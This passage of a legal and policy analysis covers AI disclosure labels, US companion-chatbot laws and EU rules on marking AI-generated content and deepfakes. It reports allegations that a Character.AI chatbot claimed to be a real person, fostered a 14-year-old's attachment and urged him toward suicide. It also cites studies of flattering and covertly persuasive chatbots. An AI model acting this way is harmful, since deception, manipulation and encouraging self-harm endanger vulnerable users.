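A notice may do little when people already know they are talking to AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this in the week before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and measured how far each person's support moved on a 100-point scale. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

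Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The researchers ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the participants shown the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that rules on persuasive AI should address a system's purpose as well as what it is.

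The label probably failed because it told participants what they already knew. Even in the group without one, at least 98% said that they had talked to an AI chatbot. A provider might cite that figure to argue that its chatbot is obviously AI, but the Commission's test also takes account of children and others whom a survey of adults leaves out. The experiment also could not show whether a label makes people leave the chat, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages.

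A second experiment, with 2,610 participants, had similar results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. A basic AI disclosure had no detectable effect. Warnings about the flattery or its consequences reduced trust slightly, by between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, and had little effect on whether people followed the chatbot's advice. Disclosing more than the fact that a system is an AI therefore does not reliably protect people. In an online shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) likewise found that labels modelled on existing e-commerce disclosures did not seem to help shoppers notice the AI's persuasion.

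Phone experiments have found very different effects of disclosure. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) randomly varied the calls that a Chinese freight platform's voice chatbot made to 11,000 truck drivers. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot cut response rates by about 11%. *Machines vs. Humans*, an older experiment with more than 6,200 customers, found that undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient human callers, but that disclosure before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

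The phone experiments measured whether people replied or bought, while the policy experiment measured opinions, so the effects are not directly comparable. Still, one plausible reason for the gap is that people who answer a call may not know a machine is calling, whereas people who open a chat window usually know they are talking to one. If so, Article 50(1) matters less to an assistant's own user than to the people its agents phone or email. The sales figures also count against Utah's approach, because a business that expects to lose customers by disclosing has a reason to stay silent until someone asks.

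## When a general assistant counts as a companion chatbot

A person can know that a chatbot is a machine and still grow attached to it. Several US states therefore have separate laws for companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like social relationship with the user. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI and prepare for suicidal users, and many must also interrupt long sessions and protect children. Legislators were thinking mainly of apps that offer artificial friends, but some of their definitions are broad enough to cover a general assistant.

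### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known case behind these laws concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app lets people talk to AI characters, and Setzer talked mostly to ones based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had supplied computing services.

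*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. She alleges that the characters stammered, showed an ellipsis as if typing, and often insisted that they were real people. One asked Setzer to stay faithful to it. He became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In their last exchange, Setzer asked the character what would happen if he came home to it right then, and it urged him to.

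The companies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the output as speech at that early stage. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A missing age check or a programmed stammer could therefore count as a defect, but a character's remarks about suicide alone could not. The judge dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported, but let the product liability claims proceed.

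In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no jury decided whether the app caused Setzer's death. The court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to reopen it or finalise the settlement. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. By then, Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

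The lawsuits shaped what legislators proposed. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that tracks state technology law, counted 13 such cases and found their main complaints reflected in many bills. The complaints were that human-like design fosters dependence and that safeguards such as age checks were missing.

### How California and New York define a companion

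The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. SB 243 does not define when a series of chats becomes a relationship.

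New York's definition is more precise. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, which may be romantic, intimate or platonic. The system must do this in three ways:

- It remembers earlier sessions and the user's preferences, and uses them to personalise the interaction and encourage further use.
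- It asks emotion-based questions that nobody prompted and that go beyond a direct response.
- It keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

A system must do all three to be an AI companion, because the word "and" joins them. Both states also exclude some products outright.

| Product | California excludes it if | New York excludes it if |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service bot | It is used only for that | A business uses it solely for that |
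| Work or research tool | It is used only for business operations, internal research, technical assistance, or productivity and analysis related to source information | Its maker primarily designed and marketed it for efficiency, research or technical assistance, or a business uses it solely internally |
| Video game character | It keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct | No specific exclusion |
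| Voice device | It is a stand-alone speaker that sustains no relationship and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response | No specific exclusion |

New York has less need to exclude games and smart speakers, because few of them are likely to do all three things its definition requires.

### What the two laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. California's followed on 1 January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The New York law's duties are in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025) and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), and its penalties are in *Section 1703* (2025).

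| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | When a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and always for known minors | For all users when an interaction begins, but no more than once a day |
| Reminders | At least every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | At least every three hours for all users |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services | A protocol for detecting such statements and referring users to crisis services |
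| Other protections for minors | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct; a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | None |
| Reporting | Yearly, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | None |
| Remedies | Injured people can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $15,000 a day |

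California requires the reminders only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, and SB 243 does not require operators to check. An operator that never learns its users' ages therefore has fewer duties than one that asks. New York avoids this problem by requiring reminders for all users.

Both states place the duties on the operator. California defines the operator as whoever makes the platform available to users in the state, which can include a company that did not build the chatbot. Orrick warns that companies that license a chatbot may know little about its full capabilities. For example, a company might license a chatbot to take bookings without realizing that it also consoles people after a divorce.

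### Testing a general assistant

Suppose the assistant from the trip example gains a memory and a warm speaking voice. It recalls where the user went last summer and that the user was getting divorced at the time.

California's law probably covers this assistant. It converses adaptively, its voice is a human-like feature, and its memory lets it continue a relationship across sessions. It can also meet some social needs, whether or not the company intends this. The exclusion for productivity tools does not apply, because people don't use a general assistant only for productivity. The exclusion for voice devices doesn't cover a phone app, and a smart speaker would lose that exclusion if its assistant remembered the user's divorce and asked about it.

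Lawyers have read SB 243 in much the same way. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims concludes that if no exclusion applies, a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it. Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that the bill might cover website chatbots and virtual assistants.

A company could still argue for a narrower reading, since the bill aims to address "emotional manipulation risks", according to an analysis published by the California Legislature (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the definition as focused on foreseeable use in emotional contexts. But that reading may do little to exempt a general assistant, because its maker can easily foresee that some people will confide in it.

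Removing the memory might not take the company's assistant outside SB 243. The law lists the ability to sustain a relationship after the word "including", which suggests that it is one way of meeting social needs and not a separate requirement. But a court could treat it as essential, because people would normally expect a companion to remember them. If the company only lets users switch memory off, the system still has the ability to remember.

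The same assistant probably falls outside the definition in New York's law. It remembers users and will discuss personal matters, but the definition also requires unprompted emotional questions. An assistant that only answers users doesn't meet that condition, though it would if it began a session by asking how the user is coping with their divorce.

Voice mode makes this line harder to draw. If a user asks for train times in a shaky voice and the assistant replies, "You sound upset. Is everything all right?", it has asked about an emotion the user never mentioned. The company could argue that the tone of voice was a prompt. Even if it lost that argument, the question alone would not show that the company had designed the assistant to simulate a relationship. The company could also rely on the exclusion for tools "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency or research, if its advertisements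 didn't present the assistant as a friend.

### Capability, marketing and use

The two laws give different results for the same assistant mainly because California's test depends on what a system can do, while New York's depends on its design and behaviour. Some proposals depend on what the company intends. The Future of Privacy Forum cites the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would cover chatbots designed or marketed to simulate companionship. A law could also depend on how each person uses the chatbot. Applied alone, these tests produce the following results.

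| Product and user | Capability | Design or marketing | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant sold for office work, whose user only makes spreadsheets | Companion | Not a companion | Not a companion |
| The same assistant, whose user confides in it every evening | Companion | Not a companion | Companion |
| An app sold as a virtual friend, whose user only practises French | Companion | Companion | Not a companion |

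A capability test lets a company classify its product before launch, but it excludes very few products built on current language models. A marketing test is narrower, but a company can influence the result by rewriting its advertisements, much as it can under the AI Act's notion of intended purpose. A test of actual use is the most closely tied to the harm, but it would require the company to monitor private conversations, and the same product would be a companion for one customer and not for another.

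The laws in force mix these tests. California's definition concerns capability, but its exclusion for customer service concerns use. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this leaves a gap for chatbots with several purposes, such as a shop's helpdesk bot that also makes general conversation. The word "only" in the exclusion suggests that such a bot no longer qualifies once people use it for something else.

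### The state laws of 2026

*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists new chatbot laws from eleven states by late August: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Arizona's legislature also passed a bill, but the governor vetoed it.

According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), the new companion laws generally cover systems designed to simulate a continuing relationship through natural conversation, memory and discussion of the user's personal life. Several definitions also follow New York's in requiring that the system ask unprompted personal or emotional questions. Most of the laws exempt systems whose primary purpose is not companionship, including virtual assistants. A general assistant is therefore more likely to escape these laws than California's, because some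 emotional use need not change its primary purpose but would disqualify it from California's "used only" exemption.

Definitions differed more among the bills introduced in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts Nebraska's LB 939, which would have covered only systems that use generative AI, with Michigan's SB 760, where coverage depends on whether a chatbot sustains dialogue about personal matters. It puts Hawaii's SB 2788 in a third group, based on how a company offers the chatbot, such as whether it is open to the public or marketed as a companion. Our assistant uses generative AI and discusses personal matters, so it would probably meet the Nebraska and Michigan tests. It would not meet a test that required it to be marketed as a companion. Nebraska and Hawaii later enacted other bills.

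The enacted laws differ more visibly in their duties. Nebraska requires reminders every three hours, but only for minors. Rhode Island requires them every three hours for all users, and its crisis protocol also covers threats to harm other people. Washington requires them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, and its protocol covers self-harm related to eating disorders. A company could meet all three reminder requirements by reminding minors every hour and everyone else every three hours. This would cost little, but it would also interrupt teenagers who were only using the assistant to debug code.

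On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a set of child protection bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). These limits go further than a reminder, which a user can ignore. New York's legislature has passed *An Act to amend the general business law*, which would prohibit AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors. In late August, Gluck and Fryc's tracker did not yet show it as signed.

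### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute, order or ruling appears to have overridden the state companion laws. Congress could override them by passing a preemption law, and it considered several versions of one during the year.

A draft House bill in June would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). Companion chatbot laws might have survived, since they mostly regulate finished products rather than development. That month the White House offered to support federal online safety laws in exchange for blocking state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end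 of September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to pass significant AI legislation before the November elections.

The bill that has made the most progress would leave stricter state laws in place. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the House passed the KIDS Act by 267 to 117 on 29 June. Its chatbot rules include transparency requirements, mental health safeguards and breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Frank Pallone, who negotiated the compromise for the Democrats, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling". Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee later advanced four competing proposals.

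In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, and it told officials to exempt child safety laws from the federal override they were to draft. A constitutional challenge may be the greater threat. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that compulsory reminders, and reports on what users say about suicide, raise free speech questions. *Garcia* left those questions open because the judge ruled only for that stage of the case and the parties settled before any appeal.

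### Whether companionship needs its own category

The argument for a separate category is that companionship can cause a harm that other chatbot rules do not address. Disclosing that a chatbot isn't human helps a customer whom a sales bot has deceived, but someone who depends on a chatbot may already know this and need a break, a crisis line or a chatbot that doesn't encourage loyalty. The harm also builds up over weeks, so a rule about a single message or picture would miss it. A separate category lets legislators require these protections without applying them to every booking form and helpdesk.

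The main objection is that a general assistant serves as a companion only some of the time. Someone may ask it to check a lease, mention that they are moving because of a divorce, and a month later be talking to it every night. The company has released no new product and changed no setting, so there is no obvious point at which the assistant became a companion. A law must either treat it as a companion from the start, even for people who only want a lease checked, or include some way to detect the change.

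Supporters of a broad definition can reply that the most important duties already depend on what happens in the conversation. An operator refers a user to a crisis line when the user mentions suicide, and sends a reminder after three hours of continuous use. Someone checking a lease would see neither, so a broad definition would burden most users very little.

But the objectors can answer that a duty triggered by something the user says does not need a companion category at all. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discussed suicide with it each week, according to JURIST. Those users need a crisis referral whether or not ChatGPT is legally a companion, and a law that exempts assistants could leave them without a legal right to one.

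This answer is persuasive for crisis referrals, which make sense for any chatbot that holds open-ended conversations. It works less well for rules against fostering dependence. A single message in which a chatbot says it missed the user is not alarming, and the harm may come only from hearing it every day. Such rules have to govern how a company designs the chatbot before anyone becomes attached to it, so they still need to define which products they cover. New York's three behaviours are more useful here than California's capability test, because a company can decide whether its assistant asks unprompted questions about feelings, but can hardly build a good conversational assistant that nobody could use for companionship.

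## Which outputs must be marked as AI-generated

A provider can check whether it meets the marking duty in Article 50(2) of the AI Act one picture, recording or answer at a time, whereas a companion law applies to a product because of how it behaves over many conversations. The provider must add a machine-readable mark and make a detector available so that people can check for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a mark that nobody can check does not satisfy the duty. Whoever uses the system may separately have to put a visible label on a deepfake.

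### Four tests for an output

The duty covers text, images, audio and video, alone or in combination. Under the guidelines' broad definitions, text includes sequences of numbers that a person can read and understand, and video includes virtual reality. If a video has a soundtrack, the provider must mark both the pictures and the sound. The provider must also mark a finished 3-D scene, but not the meshes that define the shapes of objects in it.

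The AI must also have generated or altered the content. A report that a person and a model wrote together counts. The duty does not cover a playlist, because the system only arranges existing songs, or an internal tool that copies figures from invoices into a table, as long as it does not summarise them.

The duty also applies only to output that people are likely to perceive, because its purpose is to help them tell AI content from other content. The guidelines therefore exclude anything that only machines will read, including an agent's web requests and browser actions, messages between agents that no person sees, and a model's intermediate reasoning. They do cover an email that an agent writes to a person. The guidelines also exclude source code, including its comments, and very short outputs such as single words, image captions and button labels.

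Some outputs are hard to classify under these exclusions. If an answer explains a program and then prints it, only the explanation needs a mark, because code is excluded. Some assistants also show users a summary of the model's reasoning. This summary looks more like ordinary text than an intermediate step because users can read it, but the guidelines do not address this case.

Finally, the provider checks whether one of the three exceptions in Article 50(2) applies. They cover assistive functions for standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, and systems authorised by law to detect or prosecute crimes.

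| Output | Does it need a mark? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's written answer | Yes | New text for a person to read |
| A summary of an article | Yes | It changes the content of the original |
| A translation of an article | No | The guidelines treat it as a minor alteration |
| Program code | No | A computer will run it |
| A click in a browser | No | Nobody is meant to perceive it as content |
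| An agent's email to a person | Yes | New text for a person to read |
| A photo with dust spots removed | No | Standard editing |
| A photo with a person removed | Yes, if this changes the meaning | Substantial alteration |
| A live scene in a video game | Possibly not | See the conditions for live content below |

### Where editing ends

The guidelines treat summaries and translations differently because the test is whether meaning, style or intent changes, not how many of the words are new. A good translation keeps the author's meaning even though the model writes every word afresh, whereas a summary has to leave things out, even if it reuses whole sentences from the original.

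The rule works less well for bad translations. The guidelines exempt AI translations without any condition on quality, although a mistranslation can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The exemption covers only text. If a system dubs a speech into another language in the speaker's own voice, the provider must mark the recording, because the guidelines require a mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice. They make an exception for people with disabilities who use a customised voice to communicate.

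Exempt edits to pictures include removing red-eye, blurring faces, colouring a black-and-white film and filling in the edges of an image to fit a new shape. The last two add material that was not in the original. Replacing a face or altering someone's body shape or skin colour requires a mark.

DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes these edits as a spectrum and raises the question of when removing a blemish or sharpening a photo with AI makes the result synthetic. Four days after the firm published it, the Commission approved the wording of the guidelines, which settle part of the question. Sharpening for clarity is exempt. Removing one blemish probably is too, but smoothing a whole face could be a "substantial facial modification", which is not exempt.

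The same edit can also require marking in one photo but not in another. Removing a parked car from a holiday photo changes very little, but removing it from a photo of a road accident could change what people think happened. The guidelines therefore call for case-by-case assessment, which is hard for a provider to do for millions of pictures a day.

### One system with different duties

Most image assistants can both remove dust from a picture and generate a new one. Under paragraph 92 of the guidelines, if a system can make both major and minor changes, the marking duty does not apply to outputs with only minor ones. The exception therefore applies to individual outputs, not the whole system. The chatbot duty in Article 50(1), by contrast, probably covers a general assistant whatever the user asks of it.

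A provider can mark all of its outputs or sort out which ones need marking. Sorting is fairly easy if the product has one tool for cleaning photos and another for generating them. It is much harder if a single model does both, because the model may respond to "clean this up" by generating the whole picture again. It could remove the dust and slightly redraw someone's face in the same step. The provider would then have to compare the result with the original and judge whether the meaning had changed.

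Marking everything is simpler, and the guidelines do not seem to forbid it. But a photo would then be marked as AI-manipulated even if the photographer had only used AI to remove some dust, and if enough ordinary photos carried such marks, people might stop paying attention to them. Recording what the AI did would help, since people could then distinguish "dust removal" from "face replacement".

### Live, closed and industrial uses

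Live content may be exempt from marking if people consume it immediately and nobody records, stores or shares it. The guidelines give video games and virtual reality as examples. The exemption also applies only if marking is technically infeasible and people know that AI is generating the content, for example from a notice at the start of the session.

A talking assistant whose speech is live would still not qualify if the app kept the recording or if the provider could add a watermark as the assistant spoke. A notice that the user is talking to AI meets only one of the conditions.

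Some industrial and business systems need no marking. To qualify, a system must produce strictly technical output, restrict access to a limited and predefined group of professionals at the provider and the deployer, and have safeguards against the output leaving the company. The exemption could cover an engineering drawing for internal use but not an advertisement. A closed physical product, such as a car's navigation system, still needs a mark, but simple metadata can be enough.

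### How the marks and the detector work together

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture, sound or text. The provider's software can record there that AI generated the content, calculate a short code from the content, and sign both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the statement and whether the file has changed since. Signed metadata is strong evidence while it remains in the file, but a screenshot does not copy it, and a website may remove it when someone uploads the file.

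A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, software can change many pixels by amounts too small to see, to form a pattern that a detector recognises. The pattern may survive a screenshot or some cropping. It usually carries less information than metadata, and detection is probabilistic.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a text watermark has to influence the choice of words. In one common method, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary into two halves before each new token, and the software nudges the model towards one half. A detector that holds the key counts the tokens from the favoured half. If *g* of the *n* tokens come from it, the strength of the evidence is

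*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ (√*n*/2)

The score *z* measures how far the count of favoured tokens is from the half that chance would produce. Suppose that 65% of the tokens come from the favoured half. In a text of 200 tokens, that is 130 instead of 100, so *z* is about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance. In a text of 40 tokens, the count is 26 instead of 20 and *z* is only 1.9. About one unmarked text in 25 would reach that score, so a detector that flagged short texts at that score would wrongly label many human writers' work as AI-generated.

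The detector looks for both kinds of mark. It can read the signed metadata in the original file of an AI picture, and it may still find the watermark in a screenshot. If it finds neither, the picture could be a real photograph, the output of a system that does not mark its pictures, or an AI picture whose marks someone removed.

### What the Code of Practice asks of signatories

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out specific measures for meeting the marking duty. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June, according to its announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary, and companies that do not sign it can comply in other ways. Signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

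The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both assessed the Code as adequate (European Commission, 2026). The Commission lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, so the Code covers many of the most widely used assistants.

| Technique | What the Code asks for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
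| Signed metadata | A secure, time-stamped record that AI generated or altered the content | Only for formats that can carry metadata |
| Invisible watermark | A mark within the content that is difficult to separate from it | Very short text is exempt |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Optional; the provider keeps a condensed description or a record of outputs, to compare with content that people submit later | Not sufficient alone; strict privacy safeguards |
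| Detector for marks | Free access to a tool that covers every marking technique the provider uses | Access to text watermark detection can be limited to verified experts |
| Forensic detection | Optional; software looks for signs of AI in content without a mark | Not yet reliable enough to meet the Act's requirements |

Images, audio, video, and text in a structured file such as a PDF need both signed metadata and a watermark. The experts required two layers because they found that no single technique was good enough for most content that people can share online. A provider may use one technique in future if it can show that the technique works at least as well as the two layers together.

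Signatories also promise to keep existing metadata when someone uploads a marked file, as far as technically feasible. If a user uploads an AI-made picture and asks only for dust removal, the edit needs no new mark, but the old one should stay. Signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately removing marks, and may not sell tools for that purpose.

Free-form text, such as an answer in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so the Code asks only for a watermark, and only on texts longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reads this as exempting anything shorter. On that reading, a plain 100-word email from an agent to a hotel would carry no mark, although Article 50(2) covers text that an agent writes to a person. The Act requires marking only as far as technically feasible, which may explain the difference. Article 50(1) would still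 require disclosure that the email came from an AI.

The rules are less clear for web pages. The guidelines treat markup languages as source code and exclude them from marking, but the Code gives text inside an HTML file, the usual format of a web page, as an example of text in a structured file. These positions are consistent if the tags count as code and the sentences between them count as text, so a provider whose assistant builds websites should assume that the sentences need marking.

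The Code's rules for detectors may leave ordinary readers unable to check whether a text is AI-generated. Under the Code, signatories can limit access to text watermark detectors to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because the results are less reliable. This avoids false accusations, for example against students, but is in tension with the guidelines, under which detection should be available to the people who may see the content.

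For other content, the public must have free access to a detector if the public may see the content. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users can charge for very large numbers of requests if their detector is expensive to run, but they cannot charge regulators, the media or researchers. Where feasible, each result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or another technique. A detector that requires uploads must delete them immediately after the check.

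A provider must test its marks and detectors together before launch and regularly afterwards. The tests cover ordinary changes such as compression, cropping, screenshots, printing and scanning, and paraphrasing. They also cover deliberate attacks, including copying a mark from one file to another, which could make a genuine photo look AI-made.

Each company's detector generally recognises only that company's watermarks, so a journalist checking a suspicious picture may have to try several. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They can let a shared tool query each company's detector, put a readable marker in the content to show which detector to use, build a common detector, or use a comparable solution. Freshfields notes that the second draft had required a publicly readable watermark in images, audio and video, but the final Code makes it one of these options.

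### How C2PA and IPTC describe mixed content

The Code does not name a standard for signed metadata. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media, argues that only C2PA meets the Code's description. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity's standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits. IPTC has a stake in C2PA, because C2PA records use IPTC's vocabulary to describe where content came from.

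The IPTC's digital source type vocabulary has more categories than the AI Act. Content that a generative model made from scratch is "trained algorithmic media". A photo edited with generative AI, for example to fill in part of it, is "composite with trained algorithmic media". A collage that contains at least one synthetic element is "composite synthetic". C2PA can also record actions separately, so one file can show that a camera took the picture and an AI tool later changed it.

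IPTC's categories describe how a file was made, whereas the EU exceptions depend on whether its meaning changed. Filling in a dust spot with a generative tool may make a file a "composite" in IPTC's terms, but the guidelines don't require a mark. A provider can therefore use the categories to describe an output, but not to decide whether Article 50(2) applies to it.

### California's AI Transparency Act

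California also requires hidden marks, but from fewer companies and on fewer kinds of content. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires them from anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The EU duty has no user threshold.

TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that text-generating systems meet this definition, but that the duties apply only to images, video and audio. A large chatbot that produces only text would therefore be covered but have nothing to mark. The article also reports that legislators were already considering changes to several of the requirements.

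California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires providers to offer users the option of adding a visible notice that identifies content as AI-generated and is very difficult to remove. Providers must also include a hidden disclosure, whether or not the user wants one. The visible notice rule covers content that the provider's system "created or altered", but the hidden disclosure rule refers only to content it created. An AI edit to a real photo is therefore more clearly covered by the visible notice rule.

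| | EU Article 50(2) | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which providers | All providers of generative systems, subject to exceptions | Those with more than a million monthly visitors or users |
| Media | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required |
| Visible notice | The Code encourages providers to offer one | Providers must offer one |
| Detection tool | Required; free under the Code, with a narrow exception | Required; free |

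The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, extended the act to other businesses. According to the National Law Review, it also moved the start date for providers from 1 January to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's timetable. Large online platforms and sites that offer generative models for download will have duties from 1 January 2027, and certain makers of cameras and other recording devices from 1 January 2028, according to OneTrust's *California AI Transparency Act*.

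A company that follows the EU Code already meets most of California's requirements for providers. The main addition it may need is the option of a visible notice.

### Three alleged gaps in the marking duty

Before the final guidelines and Code appeared, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) argued in *Transparency as Architecture* that providers could not comply with Article 50(2) just by adding labels to existing systems. They examined AI fact-checkers and systems that generate artificial training data, and identified three gaps: no common format for content that people and AI write together, a mismatch between the legal idea of reliability and how models behave, and a lack of guidance on explaining results to different kinds of users.

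Under the guidelines, Article 50(2) requires only a machine-readable mark, and people use the detector to find out whether content is AI-generated. Schmitt and colleagues based part of their argument on reading the article as also requiring a mark that people can understand. They feared that a model trained on visibly marked pictures would learn to recognise the marks instead of the objects. The guidelines also exclude output that only machines will process, so training data that no person will see probably needs no mark, though a dataset that people can browse might.

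There is a gap for mixed content, but it is smaller than the paper suggests. When a journalist rewrites an AI draft, no current format can reliably show who wrote which sentence, but the guidelines do not require this. Mixed content counts as synthetic, and providers need not keep a full history of it. The Code allows detectors to show which parts AI changed but does not require it.

The harder problem is that the mark may not survive rewriting. Copying the text into another program removes the metadata, and each sentence the journalist replaces weakens the watermark. The Code asks providers to test whether marks survive paraphrasing, but only as far as the technology allows. Schmitt and colleagues are probably right that heavily edited text will often lose its mark.

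Fact-checkers cannot rely on the editing exception, because judging whether a claim is true goes well beyond correcting its grammar. A written explanation of the verdict must be marked as AI-generated, but the word "false" alone would not need a mark because the guidelines exclude single words.

The Code answers much of the criticism about explaining results to different users. Detection results must be easy to understand, and the Code encourages providers to keep the more confusing details for experts. Schmitt and colleagues also wanted systems to explain why a fact-checker reached its verdict, but Article 50(2) concerns only whether AI made the content. It is still unclear whether the public will understand a result such as "no watermark found", which some people may take as proof that a picture is real. The Code allows providers to test this with user panels but does not require it.

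Under the guidelines, reliability means that the marking and detection tools correctly distinguish the system's output from other content. Schmitt and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same question, so nobody can guarantee consistent output. The objection about reliability mostly confuses consistent output with reliable marking, since a model can write a different poem every time and still mark all of them reliably.

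The objection still holds in a narrower form. The Code requires low error rates but does not say how low, so a provider whose detector misses one picture in twenty cannot tell from the Code whether that is good enough. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own.

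## What counts as a deepfake and who must act on it

People cannot see a machine-readable mark in a picture, so Article 50(4) of the AI Act also requires visible or audible disclosure of AI content. This duty covers deepfakes and some published text, and it falls on the deployer, not the provider.

### Four criteria and three pictures

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio recording or video is a deepfake if it meets four criteria:

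- It closely resembles its subject.
- The subject exists.
- The subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", which mainly means an animal.
- The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person.

Suppose an assistant makes three photorealistic pictures. The first shows the mayor from the trip example dancing at a festival that the mayor never attended. The second, for a hotel's advertisement, shows an invented family eating breakfast at the hotel. The third shows a dragon on the roof of the town hall.

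| Criterion | Mayor at a festival | Invented family at a hotel | Dragon on the town hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close resemblance | Yes, the face is recognisable | Yes, they look like real people | Only the town hall |
| Existing subject | Yes | Yes, on the Commission's reading | No |
| Person, object, place, entity or event | Person and event | Persons and place | Only the town hall |
| Falsely appears authentic or truthful | Yes | Probably, since viewers may take them for real guests | No |
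| Deepfake? | Yes | Probably | No |

The picture of the family may be a deepfake even though nobody in it exists. Under the guidelines, "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist now or could have existed in the past, because realistic inventions can also deceive people. For example, a photo of an invented crowd fleeing an invented explosion could cause panic. Deployers therefore don't need to check whether a generated face happens to match a living person.

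The reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording, because it means "existing" excludes little more than fantastical things such as dragons. The guidelines are not binding, so the hotel could ask a court to apply the word literally. But the picture might still be a deepfake of the hotel, which does exist, if the AI made the breakfast room look better than it is.

Content can meet the last criterion without containing a false statement. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates staff on the year's results. The results may be accurate, but the chief executive never made the speech.

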